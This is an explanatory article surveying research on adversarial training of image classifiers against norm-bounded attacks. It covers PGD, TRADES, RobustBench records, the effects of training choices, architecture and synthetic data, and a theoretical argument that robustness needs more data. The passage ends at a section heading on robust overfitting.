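# Whether the limits of adversarial training against norm-bounded attacks are fundamental or reflect unexplored training choices

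## What adversarial training does and how far it falls short

Adversarial training is a method for making image classifiers resistant to small, deliberate changes in their input. A modern neural network classifies everyday photographs almost without error, but someone with access to the network can make it mislabel a photograph by changing the image too slightly for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example. In adversarial training, the network learns from these examples, and the training program makes each one as hard as it can for the network in its current state.

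Adversarial training only partly protects networks against attacks. Most research on it uses CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as frogs and trucks. Since 2017, the best networks' accuracy on attacked test images has risen from about 44% to about 75%. Researchers disagree about whether it can rise much further, and about what would limit it.

### Perturbations and the two kinds of accuracy

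A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels, each with a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. A perturbation is a list of changes to those 3,072 values. A norm measures the size of the whole list as one number, and a norm-bounded perturbation is one whose size is at most a fixed budget, ε. The most common norm in this field is ℓ∞ ("ell-infinity"), which is the largest change to any single value. The usual CIFAR-10 budget is 8/255, which means all the values can change at once, each by up to 8. A red value of 120, for example, can become anything from 112 to 128. Counting only whole steps, that makes 17 options for each of the 3,072 values, or roughly 10^3780 allowed versions of one image.

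*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) explains that researchers choose the budget so that every altered version of an image within it should keep its true label, such as "frog". The paper describes robustness to these small changes as necessary but not sufficient, since an attacker might also rotate an image or shift its colours.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation, so a single misclassified version out of the 10^3780 counts as a failure. Nobody can check them all, and computing the exact figure is NP-hard (no known method does it quickly in general) even for networks with one layer. Researchers instead run attacks, programs that search for a misclassified version. An attack can miss one that exists, so the measured robust accuracy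 is an upper bound on the true one.

### The objective and the attack inside it

Ordinary training adjusts the weights of a network, θ, to reduce a loss L, a number that is large when the network gives little probability to the correct label y of an image x. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside this procedure. Their objective is

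min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is an attack that searches for the allowed perturbation δ that raises the loss most. Training, the outer part, searches for weights that keep even this worst loss small. If this worst loss were close to zero for every image, no allowed perturbation could fool the network.

For the inner part Mądry and colleagues use projected gradient descent (PGD). It begins at a random point within the budget and repeats one step:

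new x = Π( x + α · sign(gradient of L with respect to x) )

The gradient gives, for each colour value, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. PGD keeps only the sign, because under ℓ∞ each value has its own allowance and the steepest permitted move shifts all of them by the full step size α. The projection Π then moves any value outside the budget back to the nearest edge. For simplicity, the pixel from before starts at its original colour, and the step size is 2. If the loss rises with more red, less green and more blue, the first step gives 122, 62 and 202. After four steps in the same direction the pixel is at 128, 56 and 208. A fifth step would take red to 130, and the projection would return it to 128.

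The CIFAR-10 networks in that work trained against seven such steps. After each attack, the program updates the weights as usual, but on the perturbed images. Danskin's theorem justifies this update for smooth functions by showing that the gradient at the worst perturbation gives a direction that reduces the worst-case loss. Real networks are not smooth, and PGD finds only an approximate worst case, so the theorem does not strictly apply. Even so, the loss on attacked training images fell steadily in the experiments.

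PGD could still miss much worse perturbations. To test this, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around individual images. The searches ended in many different places, but the final losses were nearly equal, with no outliers. At the larger budgets, however, networks trained against attacks that take a single large step learned to handle only the narrow set of images those attacks produce and had no resistance to PGD.

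Their adversarially trained wide CIFAR-10 network reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Its accuracy fell to 45.8% against a 20-step PGD attack. They called this robustness "still far from satisfactory" and expected larger networks to improve it.

### How TRADES changes the loss

The main alternative objective comes from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They start from an identity:

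robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of images that the network gets wrong with no attack at all. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie so near the decision boundary, where its answer changes, that an allowed perturbation can carry them across. Their method, TRADES, has one term for each:

L(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ of L(f(x), f(x′))

Here f(x) is the network's output for the clean image and x′ is any allowed version of that image. (The original paper writes the weight β as 1/λ.) The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second penalizes predictions that change under attack, whether or not the clean prediction was correct. The attack inside TRADES therefore searches for the image whose output differs most from the clean output, while Mądry's attack searches for the image with the highest loss on the true label.

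The weight β directly controls the balance between the two errors. On a small network, a ResNet-18, Zhang and colleagues measured 91.3% clean and 26.5% robust accuracy at β = 0.1, 87.0% and 44.7% at β = 1, and 81.7% and 50.6% at β = 5. The last increase raised robust accuracy by about six points and lowered clean accuracy by a little over five. With a larger network and β = 6, TRADES reached 56.6% robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 47.0% for Mądry's model.

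### The present standing

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which has become the standard way to measure robust accuracy. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, or under a stronger attack if one is known.

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared the models on that leaderboard with ordinary classifiers. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in the comparison has 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255. The best ordinary classifier has 99.5% clean accuracy. Ordinary training by itself gives no protection: an ordinary WRN-28-10 scores 0.0% on RobustBench. (WRN stands for WideResNet, the convolutional network family most common on CIFAR-10, and the numbers give depth and width.)

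| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Lowest figure on RobustBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary WRN-28-10 | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, WRN-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| TRADES, WRN-34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% | 53.08% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, WRN-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse, WRN-94-16 | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Wu and colleagues, ViT-L/2 | 95.76% | 74.97% | not listed |

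The 75.28% result comes from MeanSparse, which takes the WRN-94-16 that Bartoldson and colleagues trained in 2024 and adds an operation that flattens small variations in its internal signals. A stronger attack lowers the modified network's accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below the original's, so RobustBench ranks the original first. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) gives the same ranking. Outside the leaderboard, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, report 74.97% under AutoAttack for a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The record is between 73.7% and 75.3%, depending on which attack one accepts as decisive.

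At 75.28% robust accuracy, the model fails on 24.7% of test images under attack. The identity of Zhang and colleagues splits this into 6.4 points of natural error and 18.3 points of boundary error, which counts images the network classifies correctly until they are attacked. Comparing the model's clean accuracy with 99.5% overstates the loss from adversarial training, because the best ordinary classifiers use different and better architectures. When a wide network has no published score from ordinary training, Bunzel substitutes a closely related network. His substitute for the WRN-70-16 has 95.34% clean accuracy, less than two points above the best robust model. The match is rough, but it leaves the 18 points of boundary error as the main thing to explain.

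### Five things "limit" can mean

People who say that adversarial training has reached a limit may mean any of five things, and each implies something different about the effect of adding training images, enlarging the network or tuning the settings.

| What holds robust accuracy down | More training images | A larger network | Better settings, same loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No classifier could do better | Levels off | Levels off | Levels off |
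| Too few data | Keeps helping | Helps little by itself | Helps little |
| Network too small, or a robust one too hard to find | Helps little | Helps if size is the obstacle | Helps if the search is the obstacle |
| Wrong training objective | Levels off | Levels off | Levels off until the loss changes |
| Poorly chosen settings | Helps little | Helps little | Helps at once |

A toy problem from Zhang and colleagues shows how a limit on robustness could be fundamental. Points on a line carry positive and negative labels in alternating stripes, each of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no natural errors, but an attacker can push any point into the next stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that answers "positive" every time is wrong on half the points, attacked or not, and no classifier has a lower robust error. More data or computation would not help. For CIFAR-10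 to resemble the stripes, some attacked images would have to stop showing what their labels name, or show two classes equally well, which the attack budget is assumed to be too small to allow.

A network trained on too little data can learn to resist attacks on its training images but still fail on new ones, leaving a wide gap between robust accuracy on training and test images. Wu and colleagues trained one transformer design for 1,000 epochs, varying only the share of synthetic images, which came from a generative model trained on CIFAR-10. The network reached 56.9% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack with the original images alone, and 73.8% when 90% of the images were synthetic. So neither the task nor the network's size limited it to 56.9%. The experiment does not show what kept the network from exceeding 73.8%.

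A network that is too small fails on its training images as well. Mądry and colleagues explain why robustness should require a larger network. A straight line may separate two groups of points, but separating the small squares around those points can take a much more winding boundary. In their experiments, small networks trained against PGD gave the same answer for every image, although they had been accurate after ordinary training. Training can also fail to find a robust solution that the network is large enough to represent. When Wu and colleagues trained a transformer with stochastic gradient descent, the usual procedure for updating weights, it reached only 75.1% clean accuracy. With a different procedure, called Lion, it reached 94.4%, so better weights existed that stochastic gradient descent did not find.

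The training objective may itself limit robust accuracy, because a loss is only a proxy for the number of errors. Zhang and colleagues argue that the min-max loss may be a loose bound on robust error in complicated problems. If so, training could nearly minimize that loss and still leave avoidable errors. With more data and larger networks, training would get closer to the same minimum. Robust accuracy would then level off much as it would at a fundamental limit, and only changing the loss could show whether the limit was fundamental.

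Poor settings are the least fundamental obstacle. The settings include the weight β, the length of training and label smoothing, which replaces a certain label with a slightly uncertain one. In tests by Wu and colleagues, lowering β from 5 to 3 raised robust accuracy from 70.98% to 71.31%, a little label smoothing added about half a point, and training three times as long added 1.2 points. These gains are small compared with a shortfall of 25 points, though they come from one architecture and a recipe that other researchers had already tuned.

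The five are hard to separate in practice because the effect of one change can depend on another. Enlarging that transformer from 85 million to 302 million weights raised robust accuracy by only 0.9 points when both sizes trained for 2,000 epochs. Training the larger one for 10,000 epochs added another 2.8 points. Someone who had varied only size would have seen little improvement, and might have mistaken the effect of short training for a limit on robust accuracy.

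## The view that better training choices still raise robust accuracy

In Wu and colleagues' transformer experiments, most changes to the settings moved robust accuracy by about a point or less. But those experiments started from a recipe that other researchers had spent years improving. Earlier recipes had much more room for improvement, and the case for continued progress rests on how much robust accuracy rose once researchers began to vary them.

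The main evidence comes from Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. Progress on CIFAR-10 had been slow for two years when this DeepMind group trained more than 150 robust networks. They varied one part of the training setup at a time, then combined the changes that helped. The best robust accuracy rose from 53.74% to 57.20% for networks trained only on CIFAR-10, and from 59.53% to 65.88% for networks also trained on other images. All the techniques they used already existed, although some had never been part of adversarial training.

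### How the experiments worked

As a baseline, Gowal and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10, a network with 36 million weights, using Mądry's loss against ten PGD steps. Across ten runs that differed only by chance, its robust accuracy averaged 50.80%, with a spread of 0.23 points.

For each altered recipe, they trained two networks and kept the one with the higher robust accuracy on 1,024 held-out images. This slightly favours the altered recipes, because each of their figures is the better of two results, while the baseline figure is an average. With a spread of 0.23 points, the advantage is at most about 0.13 points. Differences of two or three tenths of a point therefore mean little, but most of the effects below are larger.

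All the networks used early stopping, which keeps the weights from the moment in training when robust accuracy on held-out images is highest. Adversarial training needs this because of robust overfitting: after a certain point, robust accuracy on test images falls while robust accuracy on training images keeps rising. The final test combined AutoAttack with another strong attack, MultiTargeted. For the best networks, the paper also reports robust accuracy under AutoAttack alone, which differs from the combined result by less than 0.1 points.

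In a second series of experiments, half of every training batch came from 80 Million Tiny Images. These images had no CIFAR-10 labels, so an ordinary classifier trained on CIFAR-10 labeled them. With 500,000 of these images, the baseline reached 58.41% robust accuracy.

### The effect of each choice

The table gives robust accuracy when a single choice differs from the baseline.

| Change to the baseline | CIFAR-10 only | With 500,000 extra images |
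|---|---|---|
| None (WRN-28-10) | 50.80% | 58.41% |
| TRADES loss | 51.91% | 59.45% |
| Larger network, WRN-34-20 | 52.91% | 60.90% |
| Larger network, WRN-46-20 | 53.24% | 61.14% |
| SiLU activation function | 51.40% | 59.54% |
| Weight averaging | 52.10% | 59.14% |
| Different selection of extra images | – | 59.12% |
| Extra images fill 70% of each batch | – | 59.36% |
| Twice as many epochs | 50.16% | 56.98% |
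| No weight decay | 45.74% | 53.58% |
| One attack step in training instead of ten | 33.48% | 41.79% |

Increasing the network's size helped more than any other single change, and depth helped more than width. A WRN-46-15 takes about as long to train as a WRN-28-20, but it scored 0.96 points higher without extra images and 0.66 points higher with them.

TRADES added about one point in both series. Without extra images, this gain seems to come mostly from giving up some clean accuracy. Gowal and colleagues got nearly the same robust accuracy with Mądry's loss (51.81%, compared with 51.91% for TRADES) by training against a budget of 9.6/255 and testing at the usual 8/255. With extra images, TRADES still beat that variant by 0.7 points.

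Several standard settings were already close to their best values. Doubling the length of training lowered accuracy through robust overfitting. Without extra images, reducing the learning rate (the size of each weight update) on a smoother schedule lowered accuracy by more than three points. Augmentation methods such as RandAugment, which randomly distorts training images, help ordinary classifiers but lowered robust accuracy. Label smoothing had small and inconsistent effects.

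The choice and number of extra images affected robust accuracy. Gowal and colleagues removed duplicates of CIFAR-10 test images, scored the remaining images with an ordinary classifier and kept the highest-scoring ones for each class. Training with the top 200,000 gave 57.29% robust accuracy, the top 500,000 gave 59.12% and a million gave 58.89%. The slight drop at a million is presumably because lower-scoring images are less likely to show the class they are labelled with. Another set of 500,000, which other researchers had chosen by the same procedure with a different classifier, gave 58.41%.

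The share of extra images in each batch also matters. When they fill half the batch, each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images appears ten times as often as each of the 500,000 extra ones. Raising the share to 70% cut that ratio to about four and added 0.95 points of robust accuracy. With the million-image set, the same change added 1.32 points, which would bring robust accuracy to about 60.2%. The larger set therefore looked slightly harmful only when extra images filled half the batch.

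### Why weight averaging and smooth activations might help

Weight averaging keeps a second copy of the network's weights, θ′, and updates it after every training step:

θ′ ← τ · θ′ + (1 − τ) · θ

Training updates the weights θ as usual, and the test uses their running average θ′. With τ = 0.995, the weights from 200 steps ago still count about 37% as much as the current ones. The average therefore smooths out the fluctuations over the last few hundred steps that occur because each batch contains different images.

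Weight averaging may help by finding flatter solutions. If the loss rises steeply around the final weights, a small mismatch between training and test images can raise the test loss a lot. The average of many nearby solutions tends to lie in the middle of a wide, flat region, where such a mismatch raises the loss less. Adversarial weight perturbation, a concurrent method, supports this explanation. It deliberately disturbs the weights as well as the images during training, which produces a flatter loss, and it reached 56.17% robust accuracy without extra data. Gowal and colleagues expected some further gain from combining it with their recipe, but suspected that weight averaging already had much the same effect.

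Weight averaging may also help by making the exact stopping point matter less. Without averaging, robust accuracy peaks briefly, soon after a cut in the learning rate, and early stopping can miss the peak. The averaged weights stay near their best robust accuracy for about 25 epochs. Some of the gain may therefore be accuracy that the network had already reached and then lost.

Activation functions are the nonlinear functions that a network applies between its layers. The usual one, ReLU, returns zero for negative inputs and leaves positive inputs unchanged, so it has a corner at zero, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1. SiLU, which is x / (1 + e^(−x)), has a similar shape without the corner. Adversarial training uses gradients both to construct the attack and to update the weights. Near a corner, the gradient can change abruptly within a tiny step, which may make it less reliable for both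 purposes. A smooth function might let the attack find harder examples and make the weight updates more accurate.

Smoothness cannot be the whole explanation, since two other smooth functions did worse than ReLU in the same experiments. ELU scored 49.20% and softplus 50.61% without extra images. Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, propose that robustness depends on how sharply the function bends, which they measure by its largest second derivative and control with a parameter α. For x / (1 + e^(−αx)), the largest second derivative is α/2, so raising α sharpens the bend. It also brings the function closer to ReLU.

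They trained networks with α from 1 to 50 for three families of function. The three curves of robust accuracy differ when plotted against α, but nearly coincide when plotted against the function's largest second derivative, provided it is below 15. Robust accuracy peaks when the largest second derivative is between 4 and 10, on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes) and with three training methods. For ordinary SiLU it is only 0.5, and ReLU is at the opposite extreme. If the result holds, Gowal and colleagues chose an activation function well short of the best one.

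The suggested mechanism is again flatness. Yu and colleagues derive a formula in which the activation's second derivative adds directly to the curvature of the loss, so a tight bend in the activation can make the loss sharper. This accounts for the decline above 10 but does not directly explain why the measured sharpness also rises below 4. For low values, they argue that the activation is too close to linear for the network to be expressive enough. The formula covers fully connected networks, but the experiments used convolutional ones. Yu and colleagues also trained each configuration only once, so the edges of the 4–10 range are uncertain.

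### How much of the rise came from size

Gowal and colleagues trained a WRN-70-16, which has 267 million weights, using TRADES, weight averaging and SiLU. They also used larger batches when training without extra images and the 70% mix when training with them. Compared with the WRN-28-10 baseline, robust accuracy rose by 6.40 points without extra images (50.80% to 57.20%) and by 7.47 points with them (58.41% to 65.88%).

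Without extra images, the WRN-34-20 makes it possible to divide the rise, because it trained under both recipes:

- Enlarging the baseline to a WRN-34-20 added 2.11 points (50.80% to 52.91%).
- Changing the recipe at that size added 3.95 points (52.91% to 56.86%).
- Enlarging the network again to a WRN-70-16 added 0.34 points (56.86% to 57.20%).

Size therefore accounts for 2.45 points and the other choices for 3.95.

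With extra images, the WRN-28-10 reached 58.41% robust accuracy under the old recipe and 62.80% under the new one, a gain of 4.39 points. Moving to a WRN-70-16 added the remaining 3.08 points, for a score of 65.88%. The selection of extra images explains part of the 4.39-point gain, since the WRN-70-16 scored about 0.8 points lower (65.06%) when trained on the older selection.

The split could depend on the order of the steps, because a better recipe might help large networks more than small ones. The WRN-46-20 provides a check because it trained under the old recipe and its dimensions imply about 263 million weights, nearly the same as the WRN-70-16. It beat the baseline by 2.44 points without extra images and 2.73 with them, which leaves 3.96 and 4.74 points for the other choices. The comparison is rough because the two networks differ in shape, but it gives nearly the same split, with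 size contributing about two fifths of each rise and the other choices about three fifths.

Without extra images, the separate gains from TRADES (1.11 points), weight averaging (1.30), SiLU (0.60) and larger batches (0.88) sum to 3.89 points, almost the same as the 3.95 points gained by combining all four. This suggests that each change corrected a different weakness, because the combination would have gained much less than the sum if they had all corrected the same one.

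The recipe also worked on other problems without retuning. Gowal and colleagues used it with extra images to raise the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 28.42% to 36.88%. Some of that gain must come from the larger network, because the previous best result used a small ResNet-18. They also raised the CIFAR-10 record from 72.91% to 80.53% for perturbations limited by the ℓ2 norm, which measures the total size of all the changes.

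### Settings that earlier researchers overlooked

*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020), which appeared the same month, shows that some of the earlier stagnation came from settings that few people had examined. It compares the code and papers behind tens of adversarial training methods. Researchers had used different batch sizes, training lengths and learning-rate schedules, often without discussing them, and then credited differences in accuracy to their new methods.

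Weight decay, which pulls all the weights slightly towards zero at each update, mattered most. Three values were in common use, and Pang and colleagues trained a WRN-34-10 with each, using Mądry's loss.

| Weight decay | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, 10-step PGD | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87% | 49.45% | 46.43% |
| 0.0002 | 86.14% | 52.08% | 48.72% |
| 0.0005 | 86.07% | 56.60% | 52.19% |

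Varying the weight decay changes robust accuracy by seven points under PGD and almost six under AutoAttack, but hardly changes clean accuracy. Someone who tuned weight decay on clean images would therefore have had no reason to choose the value with the best robust accuracy. Plots of the decision boundary suggest an explanation. With higher weight decay, the boundary lies further from the images, which makes them harder to attack but does not change how the model classifies clean images that are already on the correct side.

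Mądry and colleagues used a weight decay of 0.0002 and no early stopping, and RobustBench lists their WRN-34-10 at 44.04% robust accuracy. The same architecture and loss reach 52.19% with the settings of Pang and colleagues, so different settings could have added over eight points in 2017. Raising the weight decay from 0.0002 to 0.0005 also helped TRADES, increasing the robust accuracy of a WRN-34-20 under AutoAttack from 50.59% to 54.39%.

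These results support the view that training choices matter, but they also make it harder to tell what caused past improvements. A gain credited to a new loss may have come from the weight decay used with it. Pang and colleagues also found that combining their smaller tricks added less than the sum of their separate gains. On the WRN-34-10, a smooth activation added 0.51 points and label smoothing 0.55, but together they added 0.82. On the larger WRN-34-20, the activation added 0.38 points, and label smoothing on top of it added almost nothing.

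### Architecture and pre-training

Most work on adversarial training still used WideResNets, which date from 2016, years after ordinary image classification had moved to newer designs. In *Robust Principles*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) looked for changes to convolutional networks that help under many training methods. They explored designs on ImageNet, which is much larger than CIFAR-10 and has photographs in 1,000 classes. The usual ℓ∞ budget on ImageNet is 4/255. They then tested the results on CIFAR-10.

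They recommend four changes:

- **Proportions.** The ratio of width to depth, averaged over all stages of the network but the last, should lie between 7.5 and 13.5. A standard ResNet-50 has a ratio of 32, which makes it too wide and shallow.
- **First layers.** The network should shrink the image gradually through overlapping windows. Many newer designs cut it into separate patches at once.
- **Squeeze-and-excitation blocks.** These small add-ons strengthen or weaken whole channels of the network's internal signal.
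- **Smooth activations.** On a ResNet-50, replacing ReLU with SiLU added 3.48 points under a 10-step PGD attack, far more than Gowal and colleagues had measured on CIFAR-10.

Earlier researchers had found that squeeze-and-excitation blocks reduce robustness on CIFAR-10, but they had tested only one value of the reduction ratio, which sets how much the block compresses the signal. Peng and colleagues varied that ratio and found that less compression gives more robustness, so the earlier result may apply only to the ratio tested.

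On ImageNet, the full set of changes raised a ResNet-101's accuracy under AutoAttack from 39.78% to 46.26%. The gains on CIFAR-10 were smaller. A WRN-70-16 rose from 65.02% to 66.33%. At the top of the leaderboard, where both versions trained with 50 million synthetic images, the new design scored 71.07% against 70.69%, a difference of 38 of the 10,000 test images.

Training choices have larger effects on ImageNet, partly because researchers had explored it less. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) added one change at a time to several networks. The figures below are for ConvNeXt-T, a modern convolutional network, and ViT-S, a small vision transformer that they gave convolutional first layers.

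| Recipe, each step added to the last | ConvNeXt-T | ViT-S with convolutional first layers |
|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights, basic augmentation | 37.1% | 34.4% |
| Start from an ordinary trained classifier | 41.6% | 44.3% |
| Heavy augmentation | 46.5% | 44.0% |
| 300 epochs instead of 50 | 48.6% | 48.1% |

ConvNeXt-T gained 11.5 points of robust accuracy and ViT-S gained 13.7, with no new images and almost no change in model size. Adversarial training started from a classifier trained on the same ImageNet images, and starting from one trained on a larger dataset brought no further benefit.

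Training ConvNeXt-T with heavy augmentation failed outright from random weights, but the same augmentation added 4.9 points when training started from a trained classifier. Other researchers had concluded that robust networks need weak augmentation, which was true of the recipes they tried. Changing one setting at a time would have led researchers to reject heavy augmentation and miss this gain.

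On CIFAR-10, transformers had a similar history. The best one on RobustBench, from 2022, has 57.58% robust accuracy, and many researchers thought transformers unsuited to such a small data set. The ViT-L/2 of Wu and colleagues reached 74.97% with the same 50 million synthetic images that had taken a WRN-70-16 to 70.69%. The networks are similar in size, so the extra 4.28 points came from the architecture and the training procedure. Most of the difference seems to depend on training length. After 2,000 epochs, as long as the WRN-70-16 was trained, the transformer was only about 1.5 points ahead. Wu and colleagues did not train a WRN-70-16 for the full 10,000 epochs, so how much the architecture contributes at that length is unknown. They tried Lion, the optimizer that the transformer needed, on a WRN-28-10, but it raised robust accuracy only from 67.31% to 67.42%.

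Transformers are not better in general. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares 1,440 ways of using adversarial training to adapt a pre-trained network to a new task, across 40 networks and six data sets. Convolutional networks pre-trained on large labelled data sets often did best. TRADES beat the classic loss overall, especially in large networks. Starting from an already robust network worked best when computing power was limited, but it brought limited gains for larger architectures. The study uses small training sets and networks of at most 90 million weights, and it averages results over several kinds of perturbation, so its ranking does not contradict the CIFAR-10 result. It suggests that the best architecture depends on the amount of data and training.

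### The record since 2017

The next table shows how the highest AutoAttack score on CIFAR-10 has changed over time, using figures from RobustBench. AutoAttack appeared in 2020, so earlier networks were scored retrospectively.

| Year | Network | Robust accuracy | Gain in points | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | WRN-34-10, Mądry and colleagues | 44.04% | – | Starting point |
| 2019 | WRN-34-10, TRADES | 53.08% | 9.04 | Loss and settings |
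| 2019 | WRN-28-10 | 54.92% | 1.84 | Data: pre-training on ImageNet |
| 2019 | WRN-28-10 | 59.53% | 4.61 | Data: 500,000 unlabelled images |
| 2020 | WRN-70-16, Gowal and colleagues | 65.88% | 6.35 | Size, activation, settings, choice of images |
| 2021 | WRN-70-16 | 66.58% | 0.70 | Settings: different augmentation |
| 2023 | WRN-70-16 | 70.69% | 4.11 | Data: 50 million synthetic images |
| 2023 | Modified WRN-70-16, Peng and colleagues | 71.07% | 0.38 | Architecture |
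| 2024 | WRN-94-16, Bartoldson and colleagues | 73.71% | 2.64 | Size, and data: 300 million synthetic images |
| 2024 | The same network with MeanSparse | 75.28% | 1.57 | Architecture: an operation added after training |

The table omits two entries from late 2020, at 60.04% and 60.65%, because the 65.88% result overtook them almost immediately. It also omits a 2021 network that scored 71.28% under AutoAttack but only 64.20% under another attack. The MeanSparse step at the end of the table has a similar weakness.

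The labels in the last column are approximate because most of these works changed several things together. For instance, the 2019 network trained with 500,000 unlabelled images also used TRADES and the higher weight decay that Pang and colleagues later recommended. Their weight-decay experiments showed that most of the first jump did not require a new loss function.

### How much the past gains imply about future ones

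Adversarial training has raised the record for robust accuracy by at least 14 points since the plateau before October 2020, so the slow progress of those years did not mean the method was nearly exhausted. This is a good reason to distrust claims that the present record is close to the limit.

A series of rising records is a weaker reason to expect large gains, because it would look the same whether the highest possible robust accuracy is 78% or 95%. Leaderboards also list mainly the changes that worked, so they do not show how many attempts it now takes to find an improvement.

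Gains on the leaderboard from training choices alone have shrunk. The record rose 7.83 points, from 65.88% in 2020 to 73.71% in 2024. The two steps that changed only settings or architecture contributed 1.08 points, and the other 6.75 came with more synthetic images, in one case together with a larger network. Wu and colleagues took the 0.38-point step as a sign that further changes to WideResNets would add little. Their result is the best evidence that other choices still matter, because it added more than four points with no new images.

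Many settings also have a best value, beyond which further tuning doesn't help. Weight decay, the share of extra images and the curvature of the activation function each had one. However, the best value of one setting can depend on the rest of the recipe. In 2020, going from 400 to 800 epochs lowered the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 with half a million extra images by 1.43 points, but the transformer of Wu and colleagues, which had 50 million synthetic images, improved when trained five times as long. Tuning each setting separately can therefore miss a better recipe that differs in several settings at once. Researchers have tested few of the possible combinations at full scale. Yu and colleagues, for example, tried their activation functions only on a ResNet-18 and a WRN-28-10, so their work doesn't show whether the best networks would benefit.

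Gowal and colleagues attributed their gains to "an accumulation of small factors" and wrote that "fundamentally new techniques might be needed". The size of the remaining gap supports their caution. Apart from network size, their improvements added four to five points in total, and the best network still fails on about 25% of attacked images. Closing that gap with training choices would take at least five more advances of the same size, each starting from a recipe already better tuned than the one they improved.

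## The view that too little data is the limit

Most of the rise in record robust accuracy since 2020 came as models were trained on more synthetic images. This fits an explanation from 2018 that the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 are enough for ordinary accuracy but too few for robust accuracy.

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that robustness can require many more examples than ordinary accuracy, whatever the training method. Their proof concerns a simple artificial problem, so finding out whether the same is true of CIFAR-10 requires experiments.

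### Why robustness can need more examples

In the artificial problem, each example is a list of d numbers with a label of +1 or −1. Examples labelled +1 scatter around an unknown point θ*, and examples labelled −1 scatter around −θ*. The scatter is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, independent in each coordinate. The coordinates of θ* have a typical size of 1, and σ is at most a constant times d^(1/4).

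Suppose d is 10,000, σ is 5 and every coordinate of θ* is 1. A guess of the label from one coordinate is right only 58% of the time, but a guess from all 10,000 is almost always right. A single training example is enough to build a good classifier. Its weight vector w is that example multiplied by its label, and it classifies a new example x by the sign of x's score, the sum of all the products wᵢxᵢ.

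Each weight wᵢ is 1 plus noise of about 5. For a new example labelled +1, the score averages about 10,000, with a standard deviation of about 2,550. Zero is almost four standard deviations below that average, so mistakes are very rare. The noise in the weights does little harm because it is unrelated to the noise in the new example, so most of it cancels in the sum.

With a budget ε of 0.25, an attacker can prevent this cancellation by lowering xᵢ wherever wᵢ is positive and raising it wherever wᵢ is negative. Every change then reduces the score, and the total reduction is ε times the sum of the absolute weights. Noise has raised the average absolute weight from 1 to about 4.1, so the attack lowers the score by about 10,200, which is more than the whole score.

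Averaging several training examples makes the weights less noisy and gives the attacker less to exploit:

| Source of the weights | Average score | Loss to the attack | Score after the attack | Standard deviation | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One example | 10,000 | 10,200 | −200 | 2,550 | 53% |
| Average of four examples | 10,000 | 5,400 | 4,600 | 1,350 | 0.03% |
| θ* itself | 10,000 | 2,500 | 7,500 | 500 | Almost 0 |

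The last row shows that a robust classifier exists. The difficulty is in learning it from few examples.

This difficulty grows with the dimension. Because σ is half of d^(1/4), it rises to 15.8 in a million dimensions. One example is still enough for ordinary accuracy, because there are more coordinates to add up. But averaging n examples divides the noise in each weight by √n, so reducing that noise to 2.5 now takes 40 examples, compared with four in ten thousand dimensions. The number of examples needed grows as the square root of the dimension, so a hundredfold increase in dimension requires ten times as many examples.

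Schmidt and colleagues proved this in general. For budgets ε up to 1/4, a number of examples proportional to ε²√d is enough for a robust error of at most 1%. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, any learning algorithm has an expected robust error close to one half, about the same as guessing.

The proof of the second result must cover every algorithm. A few noisy examples leave much about θ* uncertain. The best prediction from them is that new examples labelled +1 will scatter around some estimate z, and those labelled −1 around −z, with equal spread. When the evidence is weak, the coordinates of z are all small. If none is larger than ε in magnitude, the attacker can subtract z from every example labelled +1 and add it to every example labelled −1. Both groups then scatter around zero, so no classifier can tell them apart.

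The proof assumes that the learner has no prior information about θ* beyond its rough size. In the example above, someone who knew in advance that all the coordinates were equal could get a robust classifier from one example. The proof also assumes noise near the highest level that still permits learning from one example. Schmidt and colleagues point out that real images may be less noisy, and that a network's architecture already contains some prior information about images. The theorem therefore does not establish how many images are required for CIFAR-10.

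The amount of data needed for robustness also depends on the kind of data. In a second artificial problem, every coordinate is exactly +1 or −1. Rounding each coordinate to the nearer value undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, so one example is again enough for robustness. The handwritten digits in MNIST are nearly black and white, and adding a similar step to the network greatly reduced the number of images needed. It made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

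### Robust overfitting

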